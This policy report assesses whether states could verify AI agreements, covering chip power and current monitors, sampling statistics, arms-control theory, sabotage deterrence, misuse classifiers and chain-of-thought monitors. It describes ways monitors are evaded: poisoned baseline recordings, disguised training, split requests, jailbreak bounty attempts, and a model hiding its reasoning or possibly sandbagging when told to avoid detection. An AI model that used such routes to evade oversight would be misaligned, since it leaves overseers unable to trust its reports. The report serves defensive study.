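Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much secret computation an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. Some can be hidden because the same calculation can take more or less energy, depending on the chip's settings and the numbers involved. Suppose the verifier knows that a declared job takes between 100 and 150 units of energy. The operator can run it with 100 and use another 50 for secret work, and the total will still be within the expected range. In general, if the operator declares *C* operations that could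 each use between *a* and *b* units, and a secret operation uses at least *c*, the operator can hide up to *C*(*b* − *a*)/*c* secret operations. Uncertainty about cooling and idle power raises this limit, but the operator can reach it only if the chips have enough spare time.

The researchers measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out secret work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could have done if it had spent the whole period on the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed one because the secret work may use a less precise number format, which runs faster. This is an upper bound that a real operator might not reach, but the researchers found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 on the same measure. The bound fell to 0.059 when the verifier could rerun the declared work and knew more about how the chips had been running. A power meter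 is therefore weak evidence by itself but could usefully supplement rerunning.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the pattern of a chip's supply current could reveal undeclared work. He clamped a sensor to a supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. In the declared runs, the chip answered requests with a small language model or sat idle. The forbidden work was training, which he disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with answering requests or running both at once. He fitted a statistical model to recordings of the declared work alone and used it to flag any five-second window that looked different.

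The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training in the middle of ordinary answering, in episodes of five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time, so the results can't rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour on a busy chip.

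An operator might find better disguises than Kimpson's five. He reports that two earlier detectors, trained by other researchers on examples of both permitted and forbidden work, were 97 and 98 percent accurate overall, but detection fell as low as 43 percent against one disguise, a diluted form of light retraining. A second test restored detection in one of the studies. Kimpson's recordings did not include that disguise, and his imaginary operator did not adapt to the detector. He also used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, whereas the training runs that an agreement would restrict use thousands of chips.

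The operator could also corrupt the recordings that define normal work. Kimpson used 340 windows of declared work to set the alarm threshold. When he added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training, the monitor stopped detecting one of the disguised runs altogether. It still flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training, so a verifier who tested it with an ordinary training run would have thought it was working. Inspectors would need to watch the chip during the recordings and also test the monitor with disguised training.

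An alarm from this monitor means the chip did something undeclared, which may not be a violation. When Kimpson ran undeclared test programs that did no AI work, such as multiplying matrices, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which is a reason to investigate. The operator may have an innocent explanation, such as a mistake in the paperwork.

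### How much of this is ready

Three long reports on whether states could verify AI agreements appeared in 2025. One, by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is dated November 2024 but reached most readers the following June. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six separate layers of verification, any of which might eventually be enough on its own. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work.

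| | What states could use now | What the rest would take |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspection of data centers | Years of research for most methods, but less than two years for one device that fits existing chips |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, for some assurance | Substantial progress on a list of technical problems, with no date |
| Harack and colleagues | Nothing sufficient to verify rules on data center computations | Five years of serious effort at most, with some external devices possibly ready in months |

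These conclusions are closer than they look, because the reports set different requirements. Harack and colleagues want a system that protects military secrets, which nobody can build today. Scher and Thiergart observe that a state can often do without the missing technology if it allows more access. AI Frontiers goes furthest, proposing that inspectors have access to nearly everything, and so concludes that no new technology is necessary. The time needed to set up verification therefore depends a good deal on how much each government is willing to reveal.

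They also disagree about how much to rely on people. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs and interviews are the easiest methods to introduce, but are unsure how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret program with a dozen committed members might go undetected through many interviews. Harack and colleagues would use people as a parallel check and are reluctant to let an agreement depend on them.

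The device that Scher and Thiergart thought might take less than two years would sit beside each AI chip and compare the contents of its memory with the declared workload. A protective case would destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. They also liked the simpler idea of slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links to each other but only slow links to the rest. Text answers are small enough to pass through a slow link, but a large training run exchanges far more data. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see the code.

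Rerunning needs a data center that both sides trust not to leak the secrets they bring to it, which is harder to build. Scher and Thiergart, who want such a center, call it "a tall order". Harack and colleagues also need one, which the rivals would build and guard together. Baker and colleagues list even a small one among the unsolved problems. The field is young. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people spent several days working out what to build and who should build it.

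Plan A, the deal that Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026, relies heavily on this technology. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would track 98.5 percent of AI chips and run them in audited data centers called "whitesites". The plan allows one to two years to develop the verification technology and assumes that nobody will be able to build up a large stock of untrackable chips for about ten years.

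One to two years is fast by the standards of the 2025 reports. It matches Scher and Thiergart's estimate for a single device, and they thought most other methods would take longer. The missing 1.5 percent of chips also matters. Of the 20.2 million that Epoch counted, it would be about 300,000, enough for 30 data centers of the size that satellites begin to miss. Those chips would probably be scattered among many owners, so the total overstates what one cheat could assemble. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the project's own assessment concedes that many essential systems do not exist yet. (He is a different writer from Thomas Friedman, and his main objection to the plan is political.)

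A draft treaty on the website *If Anyone Builds It* deals with missing technology more crudely. Its *Article VII* lists inspectors, cameras, power measurements, declarations and reruns, among other methods. If these can't give enough assurance that chips aren't doing forbidden work, the operator must turn the chips off, and inspectors make sure they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat shutdown as the last resort. Shutdown would work today, but it would give up everything useful the chips could have been doing.

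### What random checks can prove

No verifier could rerun every job, so these schemes rely on samples. Suppose a fraction *p* of the items in the operator's records are prohibited and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. The chance that one check finds nothing prohibited is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. If *n* checks find nothing, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than 3/*n* of the recorded items are prohibited.

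With 300 clean checks, the limit is 1 percent, and with 10,000 it is 0.03 percent, regardless of the data center's size. In a similar example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who has misreported one record in a thousand. The hashes are essential because they stop the operator from inventing an innocent record after it learns which items the verifier has chosen.

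The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every violation it sees. If it recognises one only with probability *d*, each check finds a violation with probability *pd*, and the limit becomes 3/(*nd*). If the checker misses half of the violations, 300 clean checks show only that less than 2 percent of the traffic is prohibited. If it misses 99 in 100, the limit rises to 100 percent, which doesn't rule out any level of prohibited traffic.

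If a data center handles 10 million items and the verifier checks 10,000, each item has a 0.1 percent chance of being checked. Even if all 10,000 are clean, that would be consistent with almost 3,000 prohibited items in the data center. This might not matter if the agreement is about training, since a large training run fills many records and the verifier would soon sample one of them. But the sample could easily miss a few requests for help with a weapon, and having a computer check it instead of people wouldn't make it more likely to include them.

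The detection rate *d* also depends on the question. It should be close to 1 when the question is whether a rerun produced the same hash, because a computer only has to compare two strings. Baker and colleagues treat whether the declared work complied with the rules as a separate question, and Cankaya and colleagues leave compliance outside the scope of their design. Compliance is sometimes easy to judge too, as when a rule limits the size of a training run and the verifier can add up the operations.

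But suppose a military laboratory declares that it uses a certain model to answer its staff's questions. The hashes match, the reruns succeed and the electric current looks normal, but one of the answers explains how to shut down a foreign city's power grid. The laboratory ran exactly the workload it declared, yet somebody still has to read the answer and decide whether it was meant for planning an attack or testing a defense. If the laboratory won't let a rival's analyst read it, even in a sealed facility, a machine will have to read it instead.

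## The case that monitoring cannot be relied on

Some sceptics think no monitor could establish whether a rival state was keeping its word, because neither government would grant enough access. They conclude that each country would have to race the other or frighten it into stopping. Others object to the monitor itself, because an AI that reads another AI's work may be just as hard to trust as the AI it reads. Either problem would make monitoring useless, even if the other were solved.

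### Sacks's objection and the view from Beijing

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on Fox News in September 2026 that China had already rejected a slowdown and that the United States, unlike in the Cold War, had no way to check its rival's promises. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The line plays on Ronald Reagan's motto for dealing with the Soviet Union, "trust, but verify". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks predicted that China would "race ahead" if the United States paused.

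Chinese state media suspected a trick in the other direction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide and continued limits on China's purchases of advanced chips. The newspaper Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook". The Associated Press also reported that an account linked to state media had said serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that its safety rules worked on its own companies. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, was less wary and called for more dialogue on AI that same week.

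Dave Friedman combines the two suspicions in his critique of Plan A. Washington would find it hard to accept a deal that gave Chinese companies time to catch up, and Beijing would see one that preserved the American lead as containment. Like Daley, he doubts that verification can produce an agreement that one side doesn't want. That problem would remain even if verification were perfect. Sacks, by contrast, claims that verification would fail even if both sides liked the terms.

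### Why arms control is rare

Taken literally, Sacks's claim is too strong, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival look everywhere. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom do this because an inspector who can see whether a state is cheating can usually see other things too, such as how best to attack the base being inspected.

Coe and Vaynman built a model in which one state may secretly arm and the other monitors it. An agreement needs a minimum level of monitoring to keep the inspected state from cheating. There is also a maximum, above which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would do better to break the agreement and attack, or to build weapons that exploit what it had learned. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether the inspected state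 was cheating, there would be no maximum, and they show that the two states could then always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq is their most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that concealed his weapons programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office protected him, while the United States was helping Iraqis who hoped to overthrow him. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these sites. Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. A state that refuses to admit a monitor may be cheating, or it may be protecting other secrets.

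Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships. These took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and no country had to admit inspectors. Talks on limiting armies and aircraft failed. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could have told which it was making. Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and inspections would have shown France that the British promise to defend it was worth little.

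The Cold War was not as different as Sacks suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could count by satellite. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles was an exception, because those missiles moved around on trucks. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. They knew they might miss some violations, but settled for access to one production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

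Coe and Vaynman support these accounts with records of what officials wrote and said at the time, which are better evidence of motives than outcomes alone. Other scholars think domestic politics did more to prevent agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block an agreement only because monitoring strict enough to satisfy them would expose too much.

A large training run resembles a battleship in some ways, since it is big, slow and possible in only a few places. Misuse is more like the aircraft factory, because the same chips can run permitted and forbidden jobs. Coe and Vaynman draw a similar contrast in nuclear technology. Uranium enrichment takes place in a few large plants, but turning the uranium into a weapon is a small job that could be done at any one of many military bases, where an inspector would also see other secrets. By the same reasoning, China and the United States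 should find it easier to monitor each other's commercial training runs than each other's military use of AI.

Coe and Vaynman also suggest a solution in which a third party inspects everything and reports only whether the state has complied. Supporters of AI monitors propose something very similar. But both sides would have to believe that the third party would report violations honestly and that the rival's spies couldn't get hold of what it saw. The CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq even though the inspectors worked for the United Nations.

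### How much detection is enough

The minimum level of monitoring depends on what a cheat stands to win and lose. Suppose a government is considering a forbidden AI program. If nobody discovers it in time, the government gains *G* compared with keeping the agreement. If its rival discovers the program in time to respond, the government loses *L*. When the chance of timely discovery is *d*, cheating is worth on average

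(1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*.

This is negative, meaning that cheating brings an expected loss, when *d* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain equals the loss, a monitor has to catch more than half of such programs. If *G* is nine times *L*, it has to catch more than 90 percent, and if *G* is 99 times *L*, more than 99 percent.

In the example at the start of the report, a government valued a lone lead at 5, mutual restraint at 4 and an open race at 2. Cheating on a restrained rival therefore gained it 1 if undiscovered and lost it 2 if discovered. The threshold for deterrence was a one-third chance of discovery, so an even chance was enough. If the government valued the lead at 22 instead, cheating would gain it 18 or lose it 2, and the threshold would be 90 percent.

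A government that thinks superintelligence would settle the rivalry for good might value the lead even more. Raising *L* to match is difficult, because the harshest punishments, such as an attack on the cheat's data centers, also endanger the state that carries them out. The cheat may therefore doubt that its rival would go through with them, in which case monitoring has to be almost perfect to deter cheating.

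Late discovery has a similar effect. Suppose a monitor eventually detects 98 percent of forbidden programs, but a quarter of those only after someone has finished and copied the model. Then *d* is about 74 percent, and even a monitor that missed nothing would reach only 75 percent with the same delays. If the threshold is 90 percent, better sensors won't help unless they also detect programs sooner. Daley therefore wants evidence to arrive during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious runs, and penalties agreed in advance.

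False alarms raise the threshold too. If an honest state has a probability *f* of suffering the same loss by mistake, it loses *fL* on average, and the threshold becomes (*G* + *fL*)/(*G* + *L*). With *G* nine times *L* and *f* at 10 percent, the threshold rises from 90 to 91 percent. The honest state might be more concerned about the 10 percent chance of unjust punishment, and might refuse to sign.

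The speed of the forbidden work also matters. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspected state works in short periods. In each, it has a chance *λ* of completing the weapon, and the monitor has a chance *τ* of noticing the work. If the work itself costs little, the state will comply when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λT*.

Here *S* is the reward for complying and *T* is the value of having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. The part in square brackets is the chance that the cheating is revealed in a given period, either because the state finishes the weapon or because the monitor notices first. Suppose *T* is four times *S*. If *λ* is 10 percent, the monitor needs to notice the work in at least a third of the periods. If *λ* doubles to 20 percent, it needs to notice in at least three quarters. AI that speeds up AI research would therefore make monitoring harder even if the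 value of the weapon stayed the same.

These calculations give Sacks's objection its force, but whether they rule out an agreement depends on the numbers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that experts disagree about how decisive the prize would be. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence, and others think espionage would soon erase any lead. If they are right, *G* is much smaller than the racers assume, but each government still acts on its own estimate.

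A large program also gives a monitor more than one chance to detect it. If each of 11 steps has a 20 percent chance of discovery, the chance that the monitor discovers at least one is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91 percent. This assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If they are correlated, for instance because the same disguise hides every step, the chance could be close to 20 percent.

### Daley's feedback loop

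In Coe and Vaynman's terms, progress in AI may raise the minimum level of monitoring needed by speeding up the forbidden work. When better analysis also lowers the maximum level that the inspected state will accept, it starts the loop that Daley described, in which the inspected state hands over less and the verifier asks for more.

Better technology has sometimes made agreement easier, though. Talks on freezing the superpowers' nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later because both sides by then had good spy satellites. Where AI improves the analysis of satellite images, a state can learn more about its rival without the rival's permission, and may need inspectors less. Daley's loop applies mainly to records that the inspected state has to hand over, which include nearly all the evidence of misuse.

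Daley's remedy, filterability, is that the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and sent. He says that whether anyone could achieve this against a hostile government is conjecture, and he expects it only to slow the loop. The loop is plausible, but nobody yet knows how strong it is, and Daley gives no measurements of how fast secrets leak compared with how fast detection improves.

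### Deterrence by sabotage

If verification fails, a government might instead threaten to wreck its rival's most dangerous AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to attack because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would attack a rival's project before it succeeded rather than wait to retaliate.

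The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the reasoning. A superintelligence would endanger its builder's rivals whether or not the builder kept control of it, so they have a reason to stop the project either way. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and end with missiles. Even without a treaty or inspectors, the threat of these attacks might be enough to deter the builder from starting.

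But a government has to know when to attack, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that it often wouldn't. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. A sudden breakthrough might leave no time to respond, and the work might be spread over many laboratories. The spying could also provoke a crisis, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress may be able to steal its methods.

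A false alarm or a missed project could be disastrous. In one of the commentary's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and attacks. If the United States misses a real project, China gets superintelligence first.

The belief in a decisive prize makes this worse. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *q* that a rival's project is about to produce superintelligence. If it waits and the fear is right, it loses *M*. If it attacks and the fear is wrong, it loses *C*, the harm from an unprovoked attack and whatever follows. Ignoring the harm from attacking a real project, the government does better to attack when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, that is, when *q* is above *C*/(*C* + *M*). If *M* is nine times *C*, a suspicion of just over 10 percent is enough. A prize that large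 would make cheats hard to deter and put honest projects at risk of attack.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM on the grounds that it would probably happen anyway, because no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They want measures to make the standoff more stable. If they are right about how superpowers would behave, that is a reason to improve monitoring, because otherwise superpowers would make the same decisions with worse information. The original MAIM proposal includes communication and verification between the rivals.

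In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think deterrence is promising but see another weakness. If data centers become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will be left. A government might then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Racing requires less knowledge of the rival, but it is still unsafe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing later with Matthew Rendall, gave much the same warnings about war and loss of control as Katzke and Futerman, and added that a racing country might be overtaken. These dangers remain even if the rival's conduct cannot be verified. The three also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint might create the competitor it was meant to beat. They recommend cooperation with China, as well as safety measures the United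 States could take alone, which would need no verification.

### Who could trust the monitor?

Even if both governments agree to admit an AI monitor, they still need to know whether it is working for them. Engineers can't yet reliably read a model's aims from the billions of numbers inside it, so they judge it mostly by its behavior, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over. The monitor is a model too, so it has to be certified like any other. If engineers had a dependable way to do that, they could use the same method on the original AI and wouldn't need the monitor. Without one, the monitor could have the same fault it is supposed to detect. A second AI added to watch the monitor would need to be certified as well.

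Rivals have an extra reason to worry, because each would suspect the monitor's builders as well as the monitor. The two sides' AI systems might also cooperate with each other, as the American and Chinese systems do in the scenario AI 2027.

This regress is a serious problem if the monitor has the same abilities and freedom as the system it watches. But a monitor might need much less trust than an AI agent, because it has to answer only one question correctly, while the agent has to behave safely in everything it does. A method that could certify the monitor's answer might still be unable to certify the agent.

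Shulman's plan to have a weaker AI cross-examine a stronger one relies on checking being easier than doing, but for some violations checking may be harder. Factoring is a case where checking is easier. No known computer can find the two prime factors of a typical 600-digit number used in cryptography, but a laptop can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. The plan assumes that the strong AI has to provide evidence the weak one can follow. A hash or a calculation may meet that condition, but many violations don't come with such evidence. Someone who hides a flaw in a million lines of code needs to hide it only once, while the checker has to search all of it. A user can also divide a forbidden task into requests that each look innocent.

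Engineers can also limit what the monitor can do. It could read one record at a time and produce a score, with no internet connection, no memory of earlier records and no control over other machines. It could still miss a violation or raise a false alarm, but it couldn't break into a computer or copy itself. Its errors are easier to measure than an agent's intentions. If the two governments mixed 300 known violations into the records and the monitor flagged them all, they could be fairly confident, by the same arithmetic as for random checks, that it missed less than 1 percent of violations of that type.

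Confidence based on tests with planted violations assumes that real violations resemble the planted ones and that the monitor can't tell them apart. A cheater would look for violations that the test had left out. Even a monitor with no power of its own can do a lot of harm if governments respond automatically, because a single wrong score could trigger sanctions or sabotage.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed a more ambitious design in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would be non-agentic, with no goals of its own and no ability to act in the world. One part would produce theories to explain the data and estimate how likely each theory was. The other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. To guard against a dangerous agent, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the agent's next action would cause harm, and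 ordinary software would block the action if that probability was too high.

Chatbots learn by imitating text that people wrote, so they also learn to reproduce falsehoods. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by treating a statement as something to explain. For example, if an operator's log described a job as medical research, Scientist AI would take it as fact that the log entry exists and treat the truth of the description as one of several possible explanations for the entry.

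Bengio's Scientist AI proposal assumes that a system can become very good at predicting the world without developing goals. Bengio told the Guardian in 2025 that such a guardrail must also be at least as smart as the agent it controls. Two rivals would have to agree on what counts as harm, which might be difficult when the action in question is part of a military exercise. And if China built the Scientist AI, the United States would need to confirm that it had no goals and that nobody had trained it to ignore certain Chinese projects. Asking the system would not settle this, so American engineers would have to test it on violations they had staged and count the ones it missed.

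## How well AI monitors detect misuse in tests

Testers can measure a monitor's detection rate by staging violations. But when real violations are rare, how much an alarm can be trusted depends mostly on the false alarm rate.

Suppose a monitor reads 10 million exchanges a day, each a request and its answer, and 10 of them are violations. If the monitor detects 99 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other exchanges, it raises about 10 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, so only about one alarm in a thousand is true. Detecting every violation would add just one true alarm every ten days. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one in a million of the other exchanges.

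In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

*bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

An alarm multiplies the odds that an exchange is a violation by *d*/*f*, which is 990 in the example. The odds start at about one in a million, so an alarm raises them to about one in a thousand. This helps a great deal if people can read the flagged exchanges. At one a minute, 21 people could review all 10,000 alarms in an eight-hour day. But a government that acted on the alarms without reading the exchanges would be wrong about 999 times out of 1,000.

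Several alarms from the same user are stronger evidence of misuse than one. If 100,000 users each make 100 of the day's requests and false alarms fall at random, then across all innocent users, someone will get five or more in one day only two or three times a year. A user with ten alarms would deserve attention. In practice, false alarms don't fall at random, and a vaccine researcher may set off the monitor all day. A careful violator can also spread requests across many accounts, and if the operator is a government, it decides which accounts exist.

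### Screening requests and answers

Anthropic has tested monitors that screen requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of request that users may and may not make. A language model wrote examples of each kind, and the researchers added translations and paraphrases. They used these examples to train two classifiers, models that sort text into categories. One reads the request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. This design might suit a treaty, because the negotiators could write the list.

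The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report that first looked like a success was due to a fault in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers, so a verifier would have to check the installation too.

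That early version also refused requests much more often than later ones. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it automatically on attacks kept out of its training data. A model with these classifiers refused more than 95 percent of the attempts, compared with 14 percent without them. On real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 38,000 alarms a day in the example above. Running the model with them took 23.7 percent more computing. The impressive result against human attackers and the tolerable false alarm rate therefore come from different classifiers.

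*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) improved the design by replacing the classifier that read only the request with an "exchange classifier" that reads the request and the answer together. To save money, it then had a cheap classifier read every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. Finally, it replaced the cheap classifier with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one illustration, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion.

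The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack method that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
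| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. If the rebuilt classifiers cost about as much to run as the originals, the final system adds less than 1 percent to the cost of running the model. In Anthropic's month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed 5.5 percent of the traffic to the classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05 percent. In the example, that would be 5,000 alarms a day, which 11 people could review. Some of those alarms would be true, but if violations are rare, the false alarm rate is almost the same as the flag rate. That rate is still about 500 times too high for half of the alarms to be true.

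The fall in serious failures is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and luck alone would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time. Attackers also learn from earlier attempts, so the failures aren't independent. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds. The final system is probably at least as hard to break as the older one, but one failure is too few to show how much harder it is.

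### Harmless work that resembles a violation

A false alarm rate measured on ordinary chatbot traffic may be much lower than the rate at the places a verifier most wants to monitor. An agreement on biological weapons would have to cover national laboratories that develop vaccines, and such a laboratory may ask about little except viruses, which most chatbot users never ask about. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their classifiers did.

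OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's most capable public model, includes an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. SecureBio gave the model both requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the harmful requests and answered 95.3 percent of the harmless ones. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66.2 percent of the harmful requests and answered 99 percent of the harmless ones. These results count both refusals by the model itself and blocks by its monitors.

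Astra's safeguards detect more violations than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but each refusal is weaker evidence of a violation. The ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate, *d*/*f*, is roughly 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 18 for Astra. If one in a thousand requests at a laboratory were a violation, about 6 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals would be correct, compared with less than 2 percent of Astra's. The harmless questions in such a test may be harder to classify than a laboratory's everyday ones, so these percentages could be higher in practice.

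OpenAI deals with false alarms partly by checking who the user is. Life-science organisations that pass its vetting can get help that the monitors would otherwise block, although it still monitors them. This makes sense for a company, which can ask for credentials and withdraw access from anyone who abuses it, but under a treaty, the government that vouched for the laboratory would be the one suspected of cheating.

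### Reading a model's reasoning

A monitor often can't tell the purpose of a request from its text, as with the military laboratory that asks how to shut down a power grid. If an AI agent is doing the work, the monitor may learn more from the agent's *chain of thought*, the text that many models write to work through a problem before they answer. That text might show whose grid it is.

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Guan published a set of tests for this kind of monitor. Some tests add a hint to a question, and the monitor has to say whether the hint changed the model's answer. Others give the model a problem that only a few methods can solve, and the monitor has to identify the one it used. The set also includes coding tasks on which the model can cheat, with a separate check that establishes whether it did. Guan's team found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor,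 and that monitors that can read the reasoning do substantially better than those that see only actions and final answers. The system card reports the same two patterns.

OpenAI summarises the results with a score that multiplies the detection rate by the share of innocent cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it can hide differences in false alarm rates, which matter most when violations are rare. A monitor that detects 99 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent cases scores 0.98, as does one that detects 98.1 percent and wrongly flags 0.1 percent. In the example, the first would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day and the second about 10,000.

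The scores also depend on who decides what counts as a violation. One test checks whether an agent obtained the user's consent before taking certain actions. When OpenAI reviewed Astra's results by hand, it found that most of the monitor's apparent misses came from flaws in the test. Sometimes the monitor and the grader differed on which step had needed consent, even though both programs were made by the same company and applied the same rule. Two governments with opposite interests could disagree about many more cases.

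In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used a language model to judge whether a person could follow another model's reasoning, and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both. But these results describe the models' default reasoning, and the researchers warned that the method can't replace tests against models that try to evade the monitor.

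Less than a year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, it tends to write less reasoning and to leave out evidence that a monitor would need. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, but those that saw everything generally did worse. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, though much less often when the monitor could see its actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably tell whether Astra was deliberately doing badly on a test. An agreement limiting what models can do would depend on such tests.

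OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, and overall Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, agreed that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time and didn't test whether Astra could evade monitoring.

Lower monitorability also makes good behavior harder to confirm. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, and a monitor flagged 34 of the runs as serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor based its judgments on the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less, so some of the drop could be due to violations the monitor missed. Tests that didn't depend on reading the reasoning also showed Astra behaving better, so missed violations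 probably don't explain the whole drop. A verifier would face the same uncertainty if its alarms became less frequent after its rival introduced a new model, and it probably wouldn't have other tests to check against.

The most serious category of alarm is for behavior that is part of a wider plan by the AI to act against its instructions. According to the system card, this alarm has only ever gone off by mistake or in staged tests. Almost any alarm for such a rare event will produce a run of false alarms first, so this record doesn't count against the monitor.

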